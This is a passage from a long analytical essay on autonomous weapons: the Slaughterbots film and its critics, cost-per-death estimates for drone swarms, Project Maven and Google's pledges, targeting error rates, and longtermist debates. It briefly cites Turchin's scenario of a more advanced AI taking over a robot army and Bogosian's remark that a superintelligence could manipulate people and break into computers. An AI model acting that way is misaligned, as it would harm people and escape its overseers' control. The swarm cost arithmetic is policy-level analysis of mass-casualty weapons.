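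Russell also hoped that the argument would appeal to the self-interest of powerful states, which have the most to lose if a cheap weapon lets weak states kill on a large scale. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 for much the same reason. When Russell presented the case in Geneva in 2015, the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked it, but the Americans and British did not. The biological weapons precedent is weaker than he suggests. Armies could give up germs because they are hard to aim and slow to work, but every army wants a cheap drone that finds enemy soldiers.

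### Four hundred dollars a death

In 2020 Aguirre estimated that killing people with such drones would cost $400 per death. He assumed that a factory could make each drone for $100, that delivery would double the cost, and that half the drones would kill someone. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. He compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco, which might kill 200,000 people with a warhead that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions in development. At his rate, the $25 million order in the film would kill 62,500 people, so the salesman's "half a city" would have to refer to a city of about 125,000.

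The table keeps Aguirre's doubling for delivery and changes the price and the success rate.

| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 50% (Aguirre) | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | 200,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
| $100 | 5% | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $500 | 5% | 2 million | $20,000 | $2 billion |

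The success rate matters most because it could fall the most. It would also fall during an attack, since the first drones would catch people in the street, but an hour later most of the survivors would be indoors with the windows shut. Russell answers that an attacker can make up for unreliable drones by sending three to each target. If each works 80% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail less than once in a hundred attempts. But a closed window would stop all three, so their failures would not be independent.

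Many defence ministries could afford even $2 billion, but hardly any terrorist group could raise it. The figures are therefore good reason to fear states and the groups they might supply, but much less reason to fear terrorists without state support. They exclude the cost of developing the weapon, which Aguirre expected to be far lower than for a nuclear bomb.

### Drone warfare after the film

Within weeks of the film's release, attackers sent a group of home-made drones, estimated to cost about $200 each, against a Russian air base in Syria. In Ukraine, both armies have used millions of small attack drones, most steered by pilots wearing video goggles. These drones typically cost a few hundred dollars each, so Aguirre's price was low but not absurd. They are larger than the drones in the film and carry more explosive, but most cannot recognize a face.

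Countermeasures have worked better than the film's salesman claimed, but not well enough to make people safe. Soldiers jam the radio link, hang nets over roads and shoot at what gets through, and many drones never reach a target. Engineers have responded with drones controlled through an optical fibre, which an enemy cannot jam, and with software that takes over the steering for the last stretch of the flight. The defences also protect only particular roads, vehicles and bases, and no country has covered its cities in netting.

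The evidence for the film is weakest on autonomy. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell took this as proof that fully autonomous weapons were already in use, but nobody has confirmed that the drones chose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones were attacking without human oversight, but most drones in the war in Ukraine have had pilots.

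In 2017, Russell told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use pilots, and that only one who wanted tens of thousands would need to do without them. Ukraine and Russia have since used far more than that with pilots, which was possible because they spread the attacks over months. Autonomy becomes necessary when an attacker wants to hit thousands of people at once, and nobody has yet tried that. Pilots don't guarantee restraint either. Around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian operators have chased individual civilians with small drones, although the need for a person at the controls limited how many they could chase at a time.

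### Scharre's objections and the reply

The film's best-known critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was a former soldier who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. His *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, called the film excellent propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

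Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions Scharre found in the film: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep the weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to mount large coordinated attacks. He considered these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". He wrote that armies were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He proposed more layers of defence against the film's larger drones, which blast a way in for the others.

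Scharre also doubted that a ban would help, since terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons whatever states agreed. He was not even sure that a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they discriminate between targets rather well. His point about terrorists is slightly at odds with his confidence that governments can keep weapons from terrorists. The two claims are consistent only if terrorists can build just a few crude weapons themselves and would have to get large numbers of good ones from armies.

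But that is close to Russell's own view of treaties. He told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept anyone from mass-producing them, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing large orders. He wanted drone makers to do the same. Russell and Scharre agreed that a few home-made drones can't be stopped and that the main concern is large numbers. They disagreed about whether governments would build that many. If Scharre is right that they won't, governments would give up little by agreeing to a treaty against it.

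Russell, Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that states have good reasons to build large drone forces, that defence against a swarm is hard, and that terrorists could buy what armies had paid to develop. They expected larger drones to carry many small ones and release them at the last moment to get round their short battery life. In response to the officials who had dismissed the danger because they did not believe in Skynet, they wrote that the risk of Skynet was "completely unconnected" to the risk of people using autonomous weapons for mass killing. The 2015 letter had also kept its case against the weapons separate from the fear of losing control of AI.

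Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, accepted part of the reply. He expected non-state groups to carry out more drone attacks, at larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that coordinate with each other. He still thought these groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would count as mass destruction. The war in Ukraine partly supports both sides on defences. Scharre was right about nets and jamming, but Russell had told Crowder that defenders would need equipment in place nearly everywhere an attack might come, and they do not have that coverage for civilians.

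The scalability argument also supports a narrower ban than the one Russell had been seeking. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only those below a certain weight and explosive charge. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule would prohibit swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing, but worried that states would be accepting the principle that a machine may decide whom to kill. He also expected manufacturers to keep pushing at the limit. A size limit would address most of the problem for people who fear mass killing, but not for those who object mainly to machines killing people, since it would still permit an autonomous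 tank.

### Whether swarms could end civilisation

Aguirre's figures concern a city, but *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, by the existential-risk writer Alexey Turchin, considers what it would take to kill everyone. Turchin began with a deliberately crude estimate. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion and assumed one drone per person at $30, the price of a cheap camera drone, for a total of $300 billion before delivery. He assumed a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10. He thought mass production might lower it to about $1.30. Delivery would remain a serious obstacle, because even a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes.

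Turchin found that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrives late compared with narrower AI and cheap manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, perhaps less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones develop more slowly than the drones do.
- The world's military situation encourages states to build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

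The first condition looks less likely now than when he wrote, because general-purpose AI has improved much faster than the price of tiny robots has fallen. The price he described is also still far from being reached. His fourth condition comes closest to the present situation, since great powers are competing and drones are central to a major war, but no state is known to be stockpiling billions of them to use against civilians.

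He concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to cause human extinction, and put the chance at 1 percent. He did not derive that figure from the cost model, so it is best read as a guess. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. For example, drones could enter fallout bunkers through their air ducts.

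Turchin's paper also casts doubt on the claim that the Skynet risk is unconnected. He lists takeover by a more advanced AI as one way a robot army might turn on humanity. He adds that once such an army exists, the program that destroys humanity need not be intelligent. It could be a loop that repeats the instructions to find a human and kill them.

### Weber's defence of the film and the charge of hype

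Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman had argued that no machine acts independently of people, whereas *Slaughterbots* shows drones that hunt on their own. In *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary* (2021), Weber questioned the idea of a drone free of human influence, but she also suggested that the film might be among the most influential images of drones so far. In 2024 she praised it as an important step towards a better picture of AI.

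Her reason is that the film competes with two worse portrayals. Armies and arms makers present their weapons as precise and clean, and lately as examples of "responsible" AI. Hollywood presents AI as a conscious, evil mind that wants to wipe out humanity. Weber thinks this exaggerates the technology so much that the real technology seems harmless. People argue about whether a machine could become conscious, decide that it could not, and stop worrying, as the official at West Point did.

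In *Slaughterbots*, somebody has listed which students to kill, and the drones' software matches faces to the list. Weber calls the drones a collection of smart programs and accepts that such programs could become weapons of mass destruction. This is consistent with her doubts about autonomy, because the scalability argument requires only that nobody has to steer each drone, not that the drones think for themselves.

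Scharre and the Russian ambassador, who most bluntly called the film science fiction, are not critical scholars. But critical scholarship does contain grounds for suspicion. Bareis and Bächle, for example, argue that imagining such weapons helps make them seem real and near. Armies even plan with fiction, hiring writers to imagine threats that officers then prepare for. On this view, a film about an unstoppable weapon may help sell the weapon, whatever the filmmakers intend. The sales pitch in *Slaughterbots* was convincing enough to fool AI researchers, and the rest of the film shows the product doing what the salesman promised. A critical scholar who disputes claims of precision could fairly complain that the film takes them for granted.

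Weber is clearly right in her comparison with the *Terminator*. Russell reports that news outlets gradually began to illustrate articles on autonomous weapons with stills from his film instead of pictures of Terminators. But there is little evidence for the charge that the film's hype increased military demand. Armies were already building autonomous weapons before the film came out in 2017, and battlefield success in Ukraine has done much more than any film to promote small drones.

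A stronger criticism is that the film separates autonomous weapons from the piloted drones already in use. Its victims are American politicians and British students, though by 2017 people in Pakistan and Yemen had lived for years under armed drones with human pilots. Russell told Crowder that the team had looked for a name other than "drones" because American officials got upset when autonomous weapons were called that. The officials did not want their piloted aircraft drawn into talks about a treaty. The team considered 10 or 15 names, and "Slaughterbots" kept autonomous weapons distinct from those aircraft.

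## Project Maven and the pledges of 2018

When *Slaughterbots* came out, the Pentagon was already applying AI to video from the piloted drones that its officials wanted to keep out of the treaty talks. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, had set up a small team to do this in April 2017. The team's work, called Project Maven, did not involve firing weapons, but a year later thousands of Google employees were protesting against their company's part in it.

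### Software for drone video

The Pentagon had far more cameras than people to watch the footage. General Jack Shanahan complained in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that analysts spent 80% of their time on "mundane, administrative tasks". When analysts spotted something, they usually typed it into a spreadsheet.

In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work asked for software that would detect and classify objects in the video and alert analysts to them, beginning with the war against Islamic State (ISIS). To build such software, people first label the objects in many stored images. A neural network then adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. It can then mark and classify the objects it recognises in new footage. Marine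 Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, started with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

Cukor also said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon". Within months, intelligence staff were using the software against ISIS and, according to an early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, praised it strongly. The first trials used video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, but the Pentagon planned to move on to the Predator and the Reaper, which can carry missiles.

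Maven helped people notice objects such as trucks, which somebody has to do before anyone can fire at them. It did not propose targets, as some decision support systems do, and it was far from being an autonomous weapon.

Google gave Project Maven its open-source machine-learning software and the help of its engineers. The engineers' help probably mattered more, since the Pentagon could have downloaded the software without Google's permission.

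### The protest and Google's principles

By spring 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, as quoted by Wilkins. They wanted Google to end the Maven contract and promise never to build warfare technology. Some employees resigned in May. Gizmodo, which broke the story, reported about a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018) reported "dozens" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

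Google gave way at the start of June, telling staff that it would let the contract run out in 2019 and not renew it. On 7 June, it published seven principles for its work on AI and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. The list included weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

This clause might not have ruled out Maven. A Google lawyer could have argued that Maven's principal purpose was to sort video, and that an analyst, an officer and a pilot all stood between the software and any injury. An employee could have answered that the Pentagon was sorting the video partly to find people to attack. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who had signed an academics' letter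 against the contract, drew attention to this promise in *An open letter to tell Google* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

### The academics' letter and FLI's pledge

The letter that Casilli signed was ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published on 17 May. The first three names on it are Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro. Irani worked on communication and science studies at the University of California, San Diego. The letter had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* followed on 18 July. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it by its launch in Stockholm, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018).

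The two texts are nearly the same on autonomous weapons. The academics asked Google to promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use" of such weapons. FLI's signatories made that promise themselves in almost the same words, adding only "lethal". The academics also wanted Google to support a ban, while FLI's signatories asked governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws".

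The academics also wanted Google to end the Maven contract, develop no military technology, and keep its users' personal data out of military operations. FLI's signatories warned that autonomous weapons would be especially dangerous when linked to surveillance and data systems, but they did not promise to withhold such systems.

| What Google might have done | Academics' letter | FLI's pledge | Google's 2018 principles |
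|---|---|---|---|
| Label drone video for analysts | Forbidden | Allowed | Arguable |
| Recommend targets for an officer to approve | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Build a weapon that chooses and attacks people itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Give an army its users' personal data | Forbidden | Allowed | Arguable |
| Protect an army's computers from hackers | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed |

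The pledge might cover Maven because its signatories promised not to "support" the development of autonomous weapons, and the academics argued that Maven did support this. They expected object-recognition software to become the basis of autonomous weapons, because commanders who came to trust it would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. They noted that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board the drones, including armed ones. Their prediction was good. In 2023, the maker of Ukrainian drones that could recognise 64 types of military object said they attacked without human oversight. But if "support" covers any research that might one day help such a weapon, it covers most of computer vision, and many of the computer scientists who signed can hardly have meant that.

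At least nine of the first hundred people who signed the academics' letter also signed the pledge. They include Suchman, Toby Walsh, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Bart Selman, who had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who later became one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe from AI. Most of the hundred were academics, many of them anthropologists, sociologists and media scholars, but one was a US Defense Intelligence Agency imagery analyst, whose profession Maven was supposed to help. Stuart Russell and FLI's founders are not among the first hundred, but they may be among the thousand others who signed the letter. Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn signed the pledge, as did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who had taken part in the protest inside Google.

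The two texts differ more in their reasons than in their signatories. The academics wrote about particular American practices, such as "signature strikes", in which the United States kills people because of how they behave, without knowing who they are. They also objected that a company with users all over the world was using its skills to help one country's armed forces. FLI's signatories named no army or company. They feared that autonomous weapons would destabilise every country and that a single group could set off an arms race. Suchman signed FLI's pledge, although she distrusts talk of arms races. She told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that the investments people make in the name of such races create them, and that calling something a race makes spending on it look unavoidable. Cukor had used this language in 2017, when he told his audience, "We are in an AI arms race."

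Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and its three founders and Jeff Dean, then the head of AI at Google, signed individually. They could sign without giving up anything Google was selling. FLI's pledge attracted many more companies than a promise to do no military work would have, but it did not cover Project Maven, the one military AI project that had divided the industry that year.

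### Google's return and Maven's growth

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The new text promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in keeping with international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the change in a blog post on the need for democracies to lead in AI. Hassabis had signed FLI's pledge, but dropping Google's weapons clause, which covered much more than the pledge, did not violate the pledge's wording. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers, called the old clauses concessions that employees had won by protesting against Maven.

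In April 2026, after other AI companies had taken military contracts, Google agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to stop the deal and appealed to Dean. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner asks how anyone who signed the pledge can stay at the company. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces. Biddle contrasts her with researchers who had left because they feared AI might turn against humanity.

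Maven grew after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data-analysis company, soon became its main contractor, and by May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the contract's limit above $1 billion. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an operator uses it. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The operator selects the box, compares nearby aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Maven has become a full decision support system, though a person still chooses the target and how to strike it.

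In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. American forces then used the system in the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, said it had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. The system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

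Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. The Pentagon's intelligence office ran it until 2022, when the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Maven became a permanent budget programme at the geospatial agency in 2023, according to a Palantir statement quoted by DefenseScoop. In March 2026 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI office to take full charge of the Smart System. The Pentagon has since renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, because President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Stanley heads the office, but in November Pentagon spokespeople would not say who directs the Maven programme. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*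 (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the colonel appointed that summer no longer held the post. The Pentagon's refusal to name the director bears on the academics' 2018 complaint about killing "at a distance and without public accountability".

### Hitting a target and choosing one

Suchman thinks people who call weapons precise confuse hitting the chosen point with choosing the right person. She made this argument at a public meeting of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advised the Pentagon on technology.

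Simple arithmetic shows how hard it can be to choose the right person, even with excellent software. The figures here are an illustration and do not describe Maven, which began by recognising kinds of object. Suppose that 100,000 people live in an area and 1 in 1,000 is a combatant. A classifier is 99% sensitive, meaning that it flags 99% of combatants, and 99% specific, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 combatants. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 people, which is 999. The share of flagged people who are combatants is

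99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Ten of every eleven people flagged are therefore not combatants, because civilians far outnumber combatants. With a specificity of 99.9%, about half of those flagged would be combatants. If the original 99% classifier watches a front line where 1 person in 10 is a combatant, 92% of the people it flags are combatants. A company can thus truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for software that is useful at the front but disastrous over a city.

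A human check helps if the person makes different mistakes from the software. An equally accurate analyst whose errors were independent of the software's would raise the share from 9% to about 91%. But independent errors are unlikely, because of automation bias and because both usually look at the same video.

All these figures depend on somebody knowing who the combatants are. Engineers measure a classifier against people's labels for earlier images, and in a military system those labels follow the military's own categories. Suchman told Hendrix that "combatant" and "terrorist" are not stable categories in the way that "cat" is. The academics' letter cites the American practice of counting adult men as militants. If analysts labelled all 300 men in a village as militants when only 20 fight, a classifier that always agreed with the analysts would score 100%, but 280 of the people it flagged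 would be civilians. More data labelled the same way would only train a classifier to repeat the analysts' error more consistently.

The law also makes labeling harder, because a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards. The right label for the same man can therefore change within a day, even though he looks the same.

This argument is much weaker for equipment, because whether something is a tank does not depend on who labels it, and engineers can check the label. Suchman's point is strongest where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians, as in most of the wars in which the United States has used armed drones. She told Hendrix that only about 2% of the people killed in such operations were known threats. That figure seems to come from a 2012 study of strikes in Pakistan by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, where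 it referred to high-level militants. It shows that the strikes seldom killed the kind of person officials often mentioned when defending the programme, but not that nearly all the dead were civilians, since many of the other 98% may have been ordinary fighters.

### Whether better recognition spares civilians

The armed forces reply that people already make these mistakes and software can prevent some of them. In a paper for the CCW in March 2018, the United States argued that automation in finding and attacking targets could reduce harm to civilians, partly by making commanders more aware of civilians nearby.

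In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list on their screens and mistook the hospital for another building. A single map that showed protected sites, which the Maven Smart System could provide, might well have prevented the attack.

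A strike in Kabul in August 2021 is harder to classify. American analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, decided that the driver was carrying a bomb for ISIS, and killed him and nine members of his family. He worked for an aid organisation. The missile hit the car it was aimed at, and software that labelled the car correctly would have changed nothing, because the analysts had misread what the driver was doing. Their mistake is the clearest example of Suchman's argument. But the Air Force's inspector general also found that a child, whom nobody had noticed, was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. An alert from software like Maven could have stopped the strike.

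The question is therefore how often each kind of mistake happens, and whether faster targeting produces more of one than it prevents of the other. To answer this, independent investigators would need to visit a random sample of strike sites, some targeted with the software and some without, and establish who died. They would also need to know who labelled the training images, by what rules, and how often two analysts gave the same person the same label. Suchman complains in *Issues in Science and Technology* that neither the Pentagon nor allied armed forces publish the details needed to judge whether such systems work.

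The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq during the war against ISIS. They reported in 2017 that about one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition admitted. Their findings show that an army's own count is a poor basis for deciding whether its software spares civilians, though they are not evidence about Maven itself.

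Civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. CSIS says that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the measurements it cites are of speed and staff. It also says the system increased tenfold the number of targets American forces could strike in a day. If software halved the number of civilians killed per strike and an army then carried out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die. The army could reply that it was winning the war sooner, which might save lives overall, but that would be an argument about the length of wars rather than accuracy.

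Suchman rejects the comparison in any case. She told Hendrix that operations that break the law of war should not continue just because they kill fewer people than carpet bombing would. She is right about the law. But people who live under the aircraft have reason to care which method kills fewer people, and critics of military AI would have a stronger case if they said what result would change their minds.

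### What AI researchers think of military work

A survey of machine-learning researchers gives a broader view of the profession than the protest at Google. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues conducted it in autumn 2019, inviting researchers who had published at the field's two leading conferences, and published the results in 2021. About one in six of those invited responded, 524 in all. Most respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to other military uses of AI, and least opposed to logistics software.

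A smaller survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published in November 2020, asked 160 AI professionals in the United States about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most were neutral or positive. They preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones, and their main reservation was how the Pentagon would use their work.

Both results fit FLI's pledge better than the academics' letter. Many people who build AI were unwilling to work on a weapon that kills by itself but would help an army in other ways, and a project like Maven could recruit some of them. But the respondents chose to take part, and they answered before the full-scale war in Ukraine and before Google returned to military work, so the surveys are weak evidence about opinion in 2026. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of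 2,778 researchers. They asked about human extinction and about dangerous groups using AI to make things such as engineered viruses, but not whether researchers should work for armies.

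## The argument among longtermists over whether autonomous weapons matter

Some of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe thought FLI was wasting its time on autonomous weapons. They argued about it mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The movement's members, who include many longtermists, compare causes, so FLI had to show both that autonomous weapons were dangerous and that opposing them was a better use of effort than, say, preventing pandemics or learning to control advanced AI.

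In August 2017, just after Elon Musk and more than 100 others asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, Kyle Bogosian wrote on the forum that effective altruists should do nothing to stop the weapons. His *On AI weapons* (2019), published under the name kbog, concluded that they would probably do more good than harm. Anthony Aguirre of FLI made the opposite case in 2020, on the forum and on LessWrong, a site where many safety researchers write. Aguirre had not yet seen Bogosian's posts when he wrote his own, and Bogosian soon replied at length.

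### Practice for governing general AI

Aguirre's most distinctive argument was that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for agreements on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In both areas, he expected countries afraid of coming second to neglect safety, armies to work in secret, and AI systems to do things that nobody predicted. He expected the danger to come at first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence.

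The European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were already writing rules for AI, but they left out military uses to make agreement easier. Aguirre thought this meant nobody was learning to negotiate about AI where national power was at stake. He thought autonomous weapons were a good place to start because hardly anyone liked them. When FLI asked AI researchers about its Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of guidelines, the most popular was that countries should avoid an arms race in such weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* quotes him as saying they offered the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to agree on something.

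Bogosian doubted almost every step of this argument. He was not sure that the 1997 Ottawa Treaty had taught anyone much about AGI, though it banned anti-personnel landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim. He expected agreement on autonomous weapons to get harder as they became more useful in battle, and thought governments would agree more easily on civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre replied that the ban on biological weapons was a better comparison than the landmine ban, and that countries would learn little from agreements on things their armies did not care about. The war in Ukraine has since supported Bogosian's point about usefulness. Both armies now depend on small attack drones, and governments would give up more by accepting limits on them than they would have in 2020.

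On LessWrong, some commenters doubted the value of legislation itself. One saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. They also thought a rule requiring a human in the loop would achieve little if it meant someone in an office pressing "confirm" every time. Such a pointless rule could use up the goodwill that governments would need for later rules on AGI. Another believed that most regulation does more harm than good. FLI had released dramatic videos but, in this commenter's view, had not shown that new rules would help. If people came to distrust FLI's campaign, they might also distrust safety researchers when AGI was at stake.

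Aguirre answered that armies would adopt some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI did, and that without a treaty they would choose it themselves. He doubted that goodwill runs out, and thought each agreement makes the next one easier. He added that the ban on biological weapons had left the biotechnology industry healthy. He granted that private companies might develop AGI with little military involvement, which would make his work on weapons matter less.

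The first commenter was right to take companies seriously, since they built today's most capable AI as commercial products. Critical scholars would also recognize the office worker who presses "confirm," because they have the same worry about decision support systems. Aguirre's proposals would not have helped with that worry, because he set aside software that helps a person identify targets. He wanted a treaty to ban certain classes of weapon, starting with small drones that attack people.

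### Whether the weapons distract from superintelligence

Many longtermists wanted to prioritize superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it might cause human extinction, which they considered far worse than any ordinary war. Bogosian argued that keeping weapons away from such a system would hardly help, because it could manipulate people, break into computers or build robots of its own. One safety researcher told Aguirre that the post was persuasive but would not affect the researcher's own work, since solving the general problem of controlling AI would also solve it for weapons.

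Bogosian's argument is strong if the AI is nearly all-powerful. It is weaker if the AI is dangerous but limited, because such an AI might depend on weapons that people had already built and connected to a network. Aguirre conceded that if he had to choose, a treaty on powerful AI would matter more than one on weapons. But he doubted that anyone had to choose, and he thought a little more effort on weapons could achieve a lot because so few organisations worked on the issue.

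Some AI researchers complained instead that military AI received too little attention. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that academics had worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and a hypothetical rogue AGI while paying little attention to armies already deploying AI-guided weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls the "sociotechnical impacts" of AI on combat and military decisions understudied, in language close to that of critical scholars.

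Some funders also took the subject seriously. In 2022 Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, published Christian Ruhl's advice for donors, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. Ruhl agreed with Aguirre that much of the danger lay in war between great powers, including nuclear war. But he advised donors to pay for research and for confidence-building measures among the states that matter most, rather than a campaign for a multilateral treaty. Such measures are modest steps that make an army's behaviour easier to interpret, such as announcing a weapons test in advance.

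### Soldiers' lives against the risk of nuclear war

The simplest argument for autonomous weapons is that replacing a soldier with a machine may save the soldier's life. Opponents reply that governments will start more wars if their own soldiers are safe. Bogosian pointed out that body armour also makes war less dangerous for the side that wears it, yet nobody campaigns against it. He estimated that civilians make up about half of the dead in modern wars. If machines replaced every soldier and killed civilians at the same rate, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose.

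That calculation treats all wars as much the same size. Aguirre's main concern was the rare war that turns nuclear. Suppose that a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + Pn × M. If machines do the fighting, no soldiers die in it, but the probability of nuclear war becomes Py and the expected number of deaths is Py × M. Replacing the soldiers therefore changes expected deaths by

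(Py − Pn) × M − N.

Aguirre's post gives (Py − Pn)(M − N) instead. The error hardly matters when the rise in risk is large. If N is 20,000, M is 1 billion and the risk rises by one percentage point, the correct formula gives 9.98 million extra deaths and the printed one gives 9,999,800. But the printed formula gives extra deaths for any rise in risk, while the correct one does so only when the rise exceeds N divided by M, which is 1 in 50,000 in this example.

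The table keeps M at 1 billion, the lowest figure in Aguirre's range of one to seven billion deaths in the first year after a large nuclear war. A plus sign means more deaths than with human soldiers.

| Lives saved (N) | Rise in risk that cancels the gain | Net change if the risk rises by 1 in 10,000 | Net change if the risk falls by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 500,000 | +98,000 | −102,000 |
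| 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | +80,000 | −120,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 | −100,000 | −300,000 |
| 650,000 | about 1 in 1,500 | −550,000 | −750,000 |

The figure of 650,000 comes from Bogosian. He started from 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states and assumed automation would cut them by a quarter for three decades. He accepted that if autonomous weapons made nuclear war a tenth more likely, the extra risk would outweigh the lives saved. He assumed a 10% chance of nuclear war over the next few decades and four billion deaths if it happened, so such an increase would add 40 million expected deaths. But he thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic.

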